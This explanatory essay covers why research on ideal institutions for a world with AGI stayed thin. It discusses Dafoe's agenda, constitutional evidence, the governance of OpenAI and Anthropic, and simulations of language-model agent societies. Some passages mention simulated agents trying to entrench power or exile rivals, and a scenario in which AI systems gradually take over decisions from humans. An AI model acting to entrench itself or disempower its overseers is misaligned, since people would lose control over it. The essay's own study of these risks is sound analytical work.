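# Why Ideal Governance After AGI Proved Hard to Research

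## The question of how a world with AGI should be governed

AI governance is the study of the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the practical effort to improve them. It covers company charters and customs among researchers as well as treaties between states. Most work in the field deals with AI systems that exist now or that companies may release within a few years. A small part deals with the more distant question of what institutions governments, companies and publics should build if machines come to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do today, assuming these groups could cooperate well enough to build whatever institutions they liked.

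In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe put this question under the heading "ideal governance" and made it one of the field's three main branches. Few researchers took it up, and around 2020 funders and institutes turned toward work closer to current policy. That needs explaining, because people in the field took the prospect of AGI more seriously than almost anyone else did at the time. Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance that machines would outperform people at every task at about 10% within a decade and about 25% within two.

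### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions differ in detail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, requires only that a system do most economically valuable work at human level or better across a wide range of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured by human cognitive tests. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades, but it matters less for designing institutions, because under either definition machines could do much of the thinking that companies, armies and ministries now depend on people to do.

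Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly every intellectual task. The word also has an unrelated official use in the United States, where an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order borrows its definition from an existing statute on AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set, which would include a spam filter.

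Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. In the strict sense, it means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred the term to AGI because AI could change society enormously without reaching human-level cognition. Dafoe (2018) used it more loosely, for AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power.

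Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Many of the people who first worked on AI governance held this view or something close to it. Dafoe addressed his agenda to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes. He specifically mentioned the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

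Institutional design is the choice of rules for who decides what, how those people get their positions, what limits them, and how the rules can change. A club's bylaws and a country's constitution are both examples.

### Dafoe's three clusters

Dafoe divided the field's questions into the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance. The technical landscape covers what advanced AI could do, when particular abilities might arrive, whether they will arrive one by one or all at once, and how hard it will be to make such systems safe. AI politics covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers will pursue their interests as the technology develops, including the danger that rival countries or companies will race each other and skimp on safety. Ideal governance concerns what these actors would build if they could cooperate. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published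 as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe described this as a question about the institutions and constitutional foundation of a global system, and the values people would want it to serve.

He explained the division with the analogy of building a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to facts about materials, such as the price and strength of steel. Politics corresponds to the conflicting motives of developers, residents and businesses, and how they might harm one another or reach agreement. Ideal governance corresponds to the master plan, which sets out the infrastructure, laws and norms that would make the best city, so that everyone can converge on that plan.

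Dafoe argued that designing ideal governance is useful even before anyone has agreed to adopt it, partly because people can steer better toward a goal they have stated. A plan could also help with bargaining. A government that fears losing everything to a rival has a strong reason to race, but it has some reason to hold back if it can see a credible long-term arrangement in which it does well. A good enough plan might therefore make cooperation more likely. Dafoe also argued for building long-run principles into today's institutions while the stakes are still fairly low.

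I think the agenda's reasoning depends mostly on the bargaining argument, which explains why Dafoe did not want a purely philosophical exercise.

Even a just plan could not calm a race if powerful states would reject it. He therefore asked for proposals that would appeal across cultures, fit the incentives of powerful stakeholders and stay politically stable once in place.

### What the ideal-governance cluster asked

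Dafoe split the cluster into values and principles, institutions and mechanisms, and positive visions.

Under values and principles, Dafoe asked what publics, cultural groups, AI researchers, elites, governments and corporations want from AI, which of those wants they share, and how to mediate between the rest. Because values change, he also asked whether anyone could anticipate where long trends such as secularisation or nationalism are taking them, and whether some principles would "learn with us" and so keep humanity from making large mistakes out of ignorance. He singled out two principles as crucial and in tension with each other: security, which includes keeping AI safe and stabilising its development, and autonomy, which includes freedom and national sovereignty. They are in tension because reliably stopping a dangerous AI project requires the power to interfere in the internal affairs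 of states and companies.

The pages on institutions and mechanisms take up the task of turning such aims into working bodies. Together with the cluster's introduction, they contain most of its concrete questions:

- What kinds of AI should anyone develop and deploy, who should do it, for what purposes and within what constraints?
- What should be the constitutional foundation of a global system?
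- Who may take which decisions, under what conditions and by which voting rules?
- What information must pass to whom?
- What is the least intrusive arrangement that would still prevent new extreme risks?
- How can an institution withstand both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority?

Totalitarian capture happens when one person or faction takes over an institution and turns its powers on everyone else. In a tyranny of the majority, the larger group uses its votes to override the basic interests of the smaller one, and the institution may still be working exactly as its founders intended. Dafoe listed the protections that countries have combined in different ways: free and regular elections, rights of political expression, independent courts, division of power, limits on the state, constitutional rights and federalism. Some of these conflict. Elections help voters remove a would-be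 dictator, but they also give a majority its power. Entrenched rights and vetoes protect minorities from that power, but can let a small group block changes that nearly everyone needs.

AI makes it harder to balance safety against the risk that someone captures the governing authority. Dafoe thought that safety might require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with the ability to shut them down at short notice, though he allowed that several cooperating powers might keep AI safe without central control. Anyone who wanted to rule the world would have a strong reason to capture an authority with those powers. Giving it more power to prevent dangerous AI therefore makes protecting it from capture more important, and the agenda contains no proposal for achieving both.

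Dafoe gave positive visions a single paragraph. He did not expect research to produce a simple model of long-run governance any time soon, and he wanted a short, appealing picture of the benefits of cooperation to motivate people in the meantime. He reasoned that if safe development would bring vast gains and unsafe development vast losses, it is foolish to quarrel over how to divide the gains when quarreling makes safe development less likely. The paragraph's only footnote reads "Paretotopia?", a play on "Pareto improvement", the economist's term for a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

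### The least developed part of the agenda

Dafoe called ideal governance "the least developed" cluster, both in his own document and among the people working on AI governance. It fills about four of the agenda's 54 pages, compared with 19 for the technical landscape and 14 for AI politics. The pages on international security refer readers to the ideal-governance cluster for the desirable properties of a candidate world hegemon, but that cluster contains no such discussion.

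The agenda deals with institutions more than the page count suggests. Its most specific options are in the politics cluster, where Dafoe described four possible international bodies of increasing strength. The weakest would only set safety standards. The second would also verify compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions, and the third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control AI development directly, as the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed in 1946 would have controlled nuclear technology. But Dafoe offered these as ways to avoid or end a race, and he left open how such a body should choose its leaders or restrain them.

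Dafoe looked to political science for help with that. Scholars of comparative politics study how different systems of government perform, specialists in social choice analyse voting rules mathematically, and others study how people write constitutions. Dafoe advised the field to learn from these scholars and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". He was hopeful about this. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that almost all the political scientists he had spoken with found the project important, and he named institutional design and public choice among the fields with questions defined well enough for people to start work.

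Researchers were slow to take up the question. Five years later, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), scholars of politics and law in Sweden, judged in their research agenda *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that existing work on the subject was mainly descriptive or policy-oriented. They called for normative research on how global AI governance could live up to ideals such as democracy and justice, which comes close to Dafoe's question. But they started from the rules already emerging for current AI rather than from a world with AGI.

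### Two questions about one company

*AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a later set of slides by Dafoe, added "policy" alongside the original three clusters and defined it as translating long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. The imaginary case that opens Dafoe's 2018 agenda shows how policy differs from ideal governance. In it, a leading AI lab concludes that with a big push it could, in 6 to 24 months, develop superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion and possibly AI research itself.

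An ordinary policy question about this company would be whether the government should require it to let outside inspectors test the new system before release. Officials could ask whether existing law allows such a rule, who has the skill to carry out the tests, what losses a delay would cause, and whether a voluntary promise would be enough. (Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed an accord around a White House summit in September 2026.) The officials would treat the legislature, the courts and the company's owners as fixed.

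An ideal-governance question about the same company is who should control it once its decisions could affect everyone. Holden Karnofsky considered nearly this case in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* in 2022, when he helped to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI governance work. Shareholders control an ordinary corporation, so its investors would have power over a world-changing technology. A nonprofit has no shareholders, which makes it hard to raise money, and its board often answers to nobody in particular. If the founders permanently keep a majority of the votes, the company is essentially a dictatorship. Giving everyone in the world a vote doesn't suit a small, little-known company, and if the company plans to adopt this system later, someone has to decide when and how.

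Karnofsky also collected less familiar governance mechanisms, such as sortition, in which decision-makers are chosen by lot. A thousand randomly selected citizens, for example, might be paid to spend several months studying a choice before voting on it. He had spoken with the heads of more than three organisations that were struggling with their own structure, and he knew of no expert to send them to. He saw organisations adopt a common structure with a few changes and hope to work out the rest later, although redesign gets harder as more people have a stake in the existing rules.

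So in an ideal-governance question, the institutions themselves are open to choice, including ones that nobody currently has the power to create. The question need not be global or distant. A good answer to the inspection question leaves the question of control mostly open, because a company can pass every test and still be a dictatorship. The two can even conflict, since concentrating all advanced AI in one closely watched company would make inspection easier but the problem of control much worse.

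Dafoe's advice on choosing research topics suggests why the inspection question attracted more work. He thought a question was more likely to be tractable, meaning that a reasonable amount of work should bring an answer nearer, if the researcher had a promising and well-defined strategy, could work on the question in isolation, or could reduce it to facts that someone could settle. Inspection fits these criteria fairly well. The control of a single company fits them less well, and the government of a whole world with AGI fits them even less, because of three obstacles: there is little evidence to learn from, the future is too uncertain to design for, and no clear route leads from a finding to a decision.

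## Why institutional design offers little evidence to learn from

One of Dafoe's questions was which voting rules a global body should use for decisions about AI. Suppose someone answers that it should require a two-thirds majority rather than a simple one. Data can support that answer only if some existing bodies use each rule and don't differ in other ways that would explain the results. Researchers must also be able to measure those results before anyone has to choose a rule. And the reasons the two-thirds rule worked better in those bodies must also apply to the global body.

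A reader who replied to Karnofsky's 2022 post on ideal governance pointed out that "one person, one vote" has always relied on new voters being slow and expensive to produce. If someone could copy digital people at will, equal votes would favour whoever ran the most copies. Two centuries of election results include no such case, so analysing them could not have revealed the problem.

### What constitutions can teach

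Comparisons between countries supply the most data. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, set out to record every constitution that an independent state had adopted since 1789. They counted 792, of which 192 were still in force in 2006. By their estimate half of all constitutions are dead by age 18 and only 19% reach fifty. (The same scholars' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at nineteen years.)

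The researchers tested whether drafting choices affect a constitution's survival and found that ease of amendment was one of the strongest predictors. They could not measure ease by counting amendments, because many of the pressures that lead a country to amend its constitution also lead it to scrap it. Instead, they estimated the chance of an amendment in a given year under each constitution's amendment procedure, holding everything else at its average. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was a standard deviation harder. Constitutions that let a court review laws also lasted longer.

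This answer may not hold up, though it is the kind a designer wants. Ginsburg and Melton returned to the subject in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) and found that a country's amendment culture, meaning how readily it tends to amend, predicts constitutional change better than the formal rule does. Drafters can't copy that culture along with another country's amendment clause.

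Scholars can study how long constitutions survive because survival is easy to date, but a long-lived constitution need not be a good one. Chile's 1980 constitution, commissioned by Pinochet, entrenched his dictatorship and then, heavily amended, outlived it. If the wrong people captured a body with worldwide powers, its durability could be its worst feature. Elkins and colleagues themselves warned against treating long life as an end in itself.

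The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg studied whether governments respect the rights listed in their constitutions, an outcome closer to what people want from a constitution. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), they tested six political rights using data on 186 countries. Where constitutions included rights that people exercise through organisations, such as forming a union or a political party, governments protected those rights more in practice. Individual rights showed no such link. *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, their summary of a later book that extended this work, adds freedom of religion to the rights that made a difference. Including free speech, a ban on torture, freedom of movement, or rights to education and healthcare in a constitution made no measurable difference.

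Chilton and Versteeg start from the fact that a government has far more force than any court. It obeys a constitutional limit when breaking it would be politically damaging, and citizens can do that damage only if they agree that the government has crossed a line and trust one another to act. A union or a church can resist more easily because it already has members, money and a reason to fight. Even so, Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it.

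The explanation helps a drafter more than the correlation does, and also shows why the finding may not carry over to a world with AGI. A union's threat to strike matters because an economy needs its workers. A ruler who can replace workers, officials and perhaps soldiers with machines has less reason to fear any of them. Unions might still protect their members by other means, such as votes or courts, but the 186 countries can't show whether this would work, because all of their governments depended on human labour.

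The amendment finding has a similar weakness, which Elkins and colleagues nearly stated themselves. They argued that the best level of flexibility depends partly on how fast technology changes, so a rigid constitution may work where change is slow but fail where it is fast. The surviving data come from periods when technology changed at roughly the pace of railways and telegraphs, which took up 11 of the 78 articles in Germany's 1871 constitution.

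### How many states a test would need

Even if AGI changed none of these causes, there might be too few countries to learn from. Suppose that 10% of states suffer a breakdown of constitutional government in any given decade, and that some new rule would halve the risk to 5%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and a 5% significance level, meaning a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The standard approximation for the number of states needed in each group is

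n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Putting in 0.10 and 0.05 gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 states with the rule and another 430 without it.

The world has about 200 states. If half of them adopted the rule, researchers could expect about ten breakdowns over ten years among the states without it and five among the states with it. They would detect a difference that size only about one time in four. Researchers usually want a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect, and for that the rule would have to cut the risk from 10% to roughly 1%.

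In theory, waiting longer would help. A hundred states per group would supply 430 state-decades in 43 years, provided that each decade in a country was independent of the one before, no state switched rules, and the world stayed much the same. The last assumption fails even in the historical record. After accounting for the other factors in their model, Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions adopted since 1945 had about a 70% higher risk of being replaced in any given year than those adopted before 1919.

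They could detect effects only because countries replace their constitutions so often. Their main analysis contains 571 replacements in 12,454 country-years, or about one per country every 22 years, which makes replacement more than four times as common as the breakdowns in this example. Someone designing institutions for AGI would worry most about much rarer events, such as a permanent seizure of power. For a single global institution, there is at most one comparable case.

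The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the two groups differ only in the rule. Countries choose their constitutions, and a country calm enough to adopt a careful one may have been unlikely to break down anyway.

### Natural experiments, laboratory games and field trials

In a natural experiment, an outside event imposes a rule on some places and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For whole constitutions, the closest historical equivalent is probably military occupation. Elkins and colleagues identified 89 occupations and linked 42 of them to a new constitution, such as Japan's of 1946. They found no clear difference between how long these constitutions and others lasted. But an occupied country has usually just lost a war, so the constitution is rarely the only thing that changed.

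Smaller reforms give cleaner comparisons. If a law applies only to towns above a certain population, researchers can compare towns just above the threshold with towns just below it. But all these towns share the same courts, army and tax office, which are the institutions a designer of a new political order would have to invent.

Laboratory games solve the problems of variation and time, because an experimenter can assign rules at random and have results the same day. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to design a rule for sharing money. People playing an online investment game chose whether to keep their money or contribute it to a common fund, and a redistribution rule then determined how much each of them got back. The players tried the AI's rule and one designed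 by humans, then voted between them. The AI's rule, which partly corrected for unequal starting wealth and penalised people who contributed little, won the majority vote. It was also more popular than a range of standard alternatives.

People played for real money in that experiment, so its result is some evidence of what they consider fair. But it offers little evidence about whether a rule would survive attack, because no player could bribe the referee, rewrite the rules or refuse to hand over the money. The researchers also trained the AI to win majority votes, a goal that includes no protection against the tyranny of the majority, one of the two dangers Dafoe had said institutions should withstand.

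Field trials test rules in real organisations. For example, some Indian states drew lots to decide which village councils had to have a woman as head, which let economists compare how the councils spent money. Differences in spending show up within a few years, but a council's resistance to capture might take decades to show. A state government can also step in when a village council fails, whereas no higher authority would exist to step in if an institution governing the whole world with AGI failed.

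In a reply to Karnofsky, Brendon Wong, who worked on governance projects, suggested studying decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that run their votes and finances through software on a blockchain. DAOs try many unusual voting systems, get feedback quickly and publish their decisions, so a researcher could compare results directly. But DAO members, unlike people under a world government, can usually sell their stake and leave, which limits the harm a bad rule can do to them.

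### Karnofsky's search for a literature

Karnofsky looked for existing work in April 2022, partly because he wanted somewhere to send the organisations that had asked him for advice. He published what he knew and asked readers what he had missed. The main body of work he had found was social choice theory, which covers voting methods well but says little about the rest of a constitution.

Otherwise, Karnofsky had come across separate inventions. Quadratic voting lets people cast extra votes on matters they care about, at a price that rises with each vote. In futarchy, prediction markets directly control decisions. Under proportional chances voting, a bill with 70% support has a 70% chance of passing in a lottery, so the majority has a reason to bargain with the other 30% beforehand. He saw little sign of a field that collected or compared these ideas.

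He proposed three kinds of research. The first was to generate more ideas. The second was to use economics-style theory to work out which structure serves voters best, given assumptions about what they know and want. He knew of nobody using such methods to ask when a legislature should have one chamber, two or ten, or whether amending a constitution should take a simple majority, two-thirds or consensus. The third was to collect cases of unusual governance in companies, co-operatives and even group houses. He thought this work should be mostly qualitative, recording which problems came up and which didn't, because much depends on who is in charge and what habits they bring.

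Part of the gap arose because Karnofsky set aside comparisons of today's common systems and asked about radically different ones. That excluded most of political science. Elkins and colleagues had published evidence on ease of amendment fifteen years earlier, but it concerned how long constitutions last, not how well they work.

In the replies, one reader recommended the economist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for work on how communities manage shared resources, and another pointed to civil nuclear regulation as a model for AI companies. The same reader complained that writers in this area fixate on voting methods and neglect matters such as how to remove corrupt leaders or keep judges independent. But Wong, who had wanted to study the question for years, knew of no research that rated governance models by their results. An investor who had sat on several boards said company cases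 were scarce partly because the law did not allow unusual structures, so firms had mostly not tried them.

### Two AI companies as test cases

OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions. Both have tried to keep investors from fully controlling a technology that could affect everyone. They are the closest thing to a real test of how a company should ideally be governed.

From 2019, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business and had a duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

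OpenAI's directors had the formal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but they could not make the decision last because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. That is useful evidence, since a close reading of OpenAI's bylaws would not have uncovered this weakness. But one case can't show how much of the failure came from the structure and how much from the people. The directors explained their decision poorly, and a board with the same powers might have prevailed if it had made its reasons clear to the staff beforehand.

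OpenAI also changed the structure before it could be tested a second time. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, gave a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust power over its board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, explains that the trust fills four of the seven board seats, though one of the four was vacant in October 2026. Common shareholders elect two directors and preferred shareholders elect one. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business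 magazine Bilanz, reported that the trust can also stop some company decisions.

The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm that the trust controls the company. The company's certificate of incorporation gives other shareholders no way to override the trust, and loops inferred from this that any procedure for dissolving the trust must be in the agreement.

Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 proposed further changes to its governance. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single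 special share. The trust would still elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

If that reading is right, the most important test of the trust may not come for many years. The appointment of directors shows that the trust can do its routine work, but not that it could win a dispute with the founders. OpenAI's experience suggests that the outcome of such a dispute would depend on the employees as much as on the documents.

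The comparison is a weak natural experiment. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two cases are not independent. The founders also chose their structure, and people who choose an unusual structure may run a company differently under any rules. The cases fit Karnofsky's third kind of research much better, as entries in a record of what went wrong and why. Unlike most other evidence, they come from companies that build advanced AI and face some of the pressures that a designer would have to plan for.

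### Societies of language-model agents

Researchers can use simulations to get around the shortage of cases. They give language models roles in an artificial society, set the rules and watch what happens. They can run hundreds of these societies, changing one rule at a time, and get the results within days.

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small country of 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. The agents had elaborate personalities with traumas and hidden agendas. Each run lasted ten legislative sessions and included a 40% budget shortfall and a water shortage. In some runs the agents had a minimal charter and debated freely, while in others they had a charter of principles, with or without an AI mediator. A "power-preservation index" counted signs that agents were trying to entrench themselves, such as proposals to ban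 an opposition party from a debate.

The index averaged 1.85 under the minimal charter, 0.92 with the charter of principles and 0.45 when the researchers added the mediator. These differences are large, but the researchers applied the charter by inserting instructions into the legislators' and executive's prompts, telling them among other things to put public welfare first. The index measured self-serving language in what the agents said and wrote, so the experiment partly tested whether models told to sound public-spirited do so. A human politician can swear to uphold a charter and then ignore it. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledged that they had run only a few simulations of each design and that their index could miss subtle manipulation.

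Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used software to search for the rules in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. They placed six agents in two teams on a six-by-six grid, where the agents gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, an "overseer" eliminated whichever agent had contributed least. They scored each society from 0 to 1, adding points for finished work and survivors and subtracting points for conflict. A constitution with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. Claude Opus 4.5, which was given the objective, wrote one that scored 0.332. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered the best constitutions found so far and tested the results, produced one that scored 0.556.

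The entire gap between the helpful-and-honest constitution and the evolved one came from productivity. Neither had any conflict, and in both a third of the agents survived, the most the game allowed. The last big improvement in the search came from a rule telling agents to deposit their materials before doing anything else. That rule helps agents build, but it has little to do with who should hold power or how to remove them. The search also optimised a score the researchers had chosen, whereas in politics people disagree about what to optimise.

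Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran a more controlled experiment. Four buyers and four sellers traded a single good under five sets of market rules, with the same models, values and costs each time. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and a central procedure matches them, the agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade. When the rules paired them off at random to bargain, they achieved 56.4%. Since only the rules changed, the rules caused the difference. The results for each model are less encouraging for anyone hoping to find the best rule:

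| Share of possible gains achieved (%) | Call market | Sellers post prices | Buyers post prices | Continuous double auction | Bargaining in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 35.2 | 81.0 |

In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own. This auction was the best of the five systems for Claude Sonnet and the worst for Gemini, so a designer who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

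Even the wording of a prompt can matter more than the rules. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. They described the player's character in prose, bullet points or a table, without changing the content. Changing the format moved the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in one model, while the same change moved it by one point in another.

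These results are a serious problem if the agents are meant to represent people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that a model can match people's overall behaviour while getting individuals wrong, and concluded that simulations can't yet replace experiments with humans. Questions about untried institutions are always about counterfactual conditions, and *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warned that agents which behave plausibly in familiar conditions may fail in counterfactual ones.

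This objection has a partial answer for a world with AGI, where many participants in institutions may be AI systems. An experiment on language models would then study some of the real participants rather than stand-ins for people. But the models in Chupilkin's table all date from 2025, and the market that works best already differs from one model to another. Findings about them may not apply to their successors, let alone to AGI.

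The simulations also leave out much of the problem of power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) noted that earlier experiments on shared resources either gave all agents equal powers or had researchers impose the institutions. None had given one agent the formal right to take everything left in the common pool, so the paper introduced a simulation that does. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let agents who share a fishery write their own laws as short computer programs. The agents debate and vote on the proposals, and the winning laws apply in later rounds. Those laws can fine agents, move resources between them or exile them.

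Experiments like these could be useful for finding flaws. If agents find a way to exile their rivals under a proposed set of rules, the rules have a loophole, even if the agents are nothing like people. The designer learns much less when the agents find no loophole, because a cleverer agent might have found one. Ye and colleagues similarly distinguished using a simulation to suggest possibilities, which needs only modest checks, from using it to recommend a policy, which needs the strictest.

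## Why the post-AGI world could not be specified well enough to design for

Kumar and colleagues had to decide what their simulated society was like before they could search for its best constitution. Someone designing institutions for a world with AGI needs a similar description but doesn't get to choose it. Nobody knows how many organisations will have AGI, whether most people will still have jobs, or whether all the voters will be human.

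### Risk and deep uncertainty

A gambler at a roulette table faces ordinary risk. A European wheel has 37 slots, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 times the stake. The average result of betting one euro is therefore

(1/37) × 35 − (36/37) × 1 = −1/37

or a loss of about 2.7 cents. The gambler doesn't know where the ball will land, but knows enough to judge the bet.

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) uses roulette to illustrate how much standard decision theory assumes. The theory starts with a decision table that has an action in each row, a possible state of the world in each column, and a consequence in each cell. The decision maker gives each column a probability and each cell a value, then picks the row with the highest probability-weighted average value. Theorists also have rules for people who can't supply probabilities, such as picking the row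 whose worst result is least bad. But even those rules assume that someone has already listed the actions, states and consequences.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term planning, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision dispute, at least one of three things: the model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value of the possible outcomes.

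For a world with AGI, the possible outcomes, their probabilities and the goals of governance are all in doubt. In a September 2020 essay, Dafoe described three rival pictures of AI's future. In the first, one superintelligent system or a handful of them outclasses everyone else. In the second, a varied "ecology" of AI systems and services develops, and no single system is in charge. In the third, AI resembles electricity or the steam engine, and changes armies, labour markets and governments even if no system is especially powerful. A designer who believes the first picture will worry about who controls the dominant systems, while one who believes the third will worry about competition law and arms control. Dafoe took all three seriously, but there are no past AGI transitions from which to calculate their probabilities. People who agreed on the facts could still disagree about how much national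 autonomy to give up for safety.

Regulators of present-day AI face some of this difficulty too. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) objected that this assumes somebody can estimate the probability of harm, even for systems whose effects nobody has yet seen. A regulator can at least watch such a system in use and correct the estimate, which a designer working on a post-AGI constitution in 2018 could not do.

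### Six facts a designer would need

The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "strategic parameters" for features of the world that determine which policies make sense. It found that most work in the field was aimed at reducing uncertainty about these parameters, and that fewer researchers had drafted concrete proposals. Studying the parameters before drafting proposals is reasonable, as a few of them show.

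| Unknown fact | Three possible answers | A choice that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a member | Only humans; humans and a limited number of digital people; humans and unlimited digital copies | Who may vote |
| Whether human labour still gives bargaining power | Employers need most workers; they need a few professions; they need almost nobody | Whether a right to strike protects anyone |
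| Who controls force | States with human soldiers; states with automated armies; one AGI project | Who can enforce a court's ruling |
| How many AGI projects exist | One; a few; many | Whether rivals can restrain each other |
| How fast change comes | Over decades; over years; over months | How long officials serve |
| Whether AI systems hold office | They only advise; they hold some offices; they make most decisions | How to remove an official |

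Even rules that look simple depend on these facts. A four-year term gives voters regular control over a government when society changes slowly. If AI brought a decade's worth of change each year, the same term would span forty years' worth, and every important decision might be made before the next election. Courts depend on who controls force, because a ruler who orders troops to ignore a ruling needs them to obey. Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, but an automated army might not.

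Formal roles could also mislead a designer about who held power. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagined a world around 2049 in which people still vote but AI systems make the important decisions.

If six facts about the world could each turn out three ways, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible worlds. A rule that depends on only three of those facts could need up to 3³ = 27 versions, though in practice it would need fewer because one version would suit several cases. For example, a rule might let the executive act without the legislature for thirty days in an emergency. Thirty days may be harmless when change is slow, soldiers are human and a human holds the office, but it may be long enough to end the republic when change is fast, the army is automated and an AI system is in charge.

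Moderate confidence about each fact doesn't help much either. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the six answers, and whose errors are independent, has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of being right about all of them. At 60% confidence, the chance falls below 5%.

The number 729 is only an illustration. Some combinations are unlikely because the facts affect each other. Very fast progress, for example, would make it easier for one project to pull ahead of the rest and take control of force as well. But three answers per fact also miss some distinctions. "Digital people" could mean faithful copies of living people or new kinds of minds with no human ancestor, and a fair constitution might treat the two differently.

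### Testing a rule against many worlds

Planners in other fields can fairly reply that a designer doesn't need to guess which world will arrive. Lempert and colleagues proposed using computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, then looking for a strategy that does reasonably well across most of them. By that standard, 729 worlds is a small number. When they applied the method to global sustainable development over the twenty-first century, they found no fixed strategy that did well across the range of futures, so they turned to strategies that adjust as events unfold.

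Helgeson described a way to make the job smaller still by starting from a policy and asking under what conditions it would fail. In one simplified example, engineers asked whether Boston's existing reservoirs could meet the city's water demand with 95% reliability in a changed climate. They worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would push reliability below 95%, without forecasting the climate in detail. That divided all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough", and scientists then only had to judge how likely each group was.

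A designer could treat a constitution the same way. To test the rule of one person, one vote, it may be enough to ask whether anyone could create voters faster than everyone else could respond. The designer can then skip most of the 729 cases and still identify a dangerous rule.

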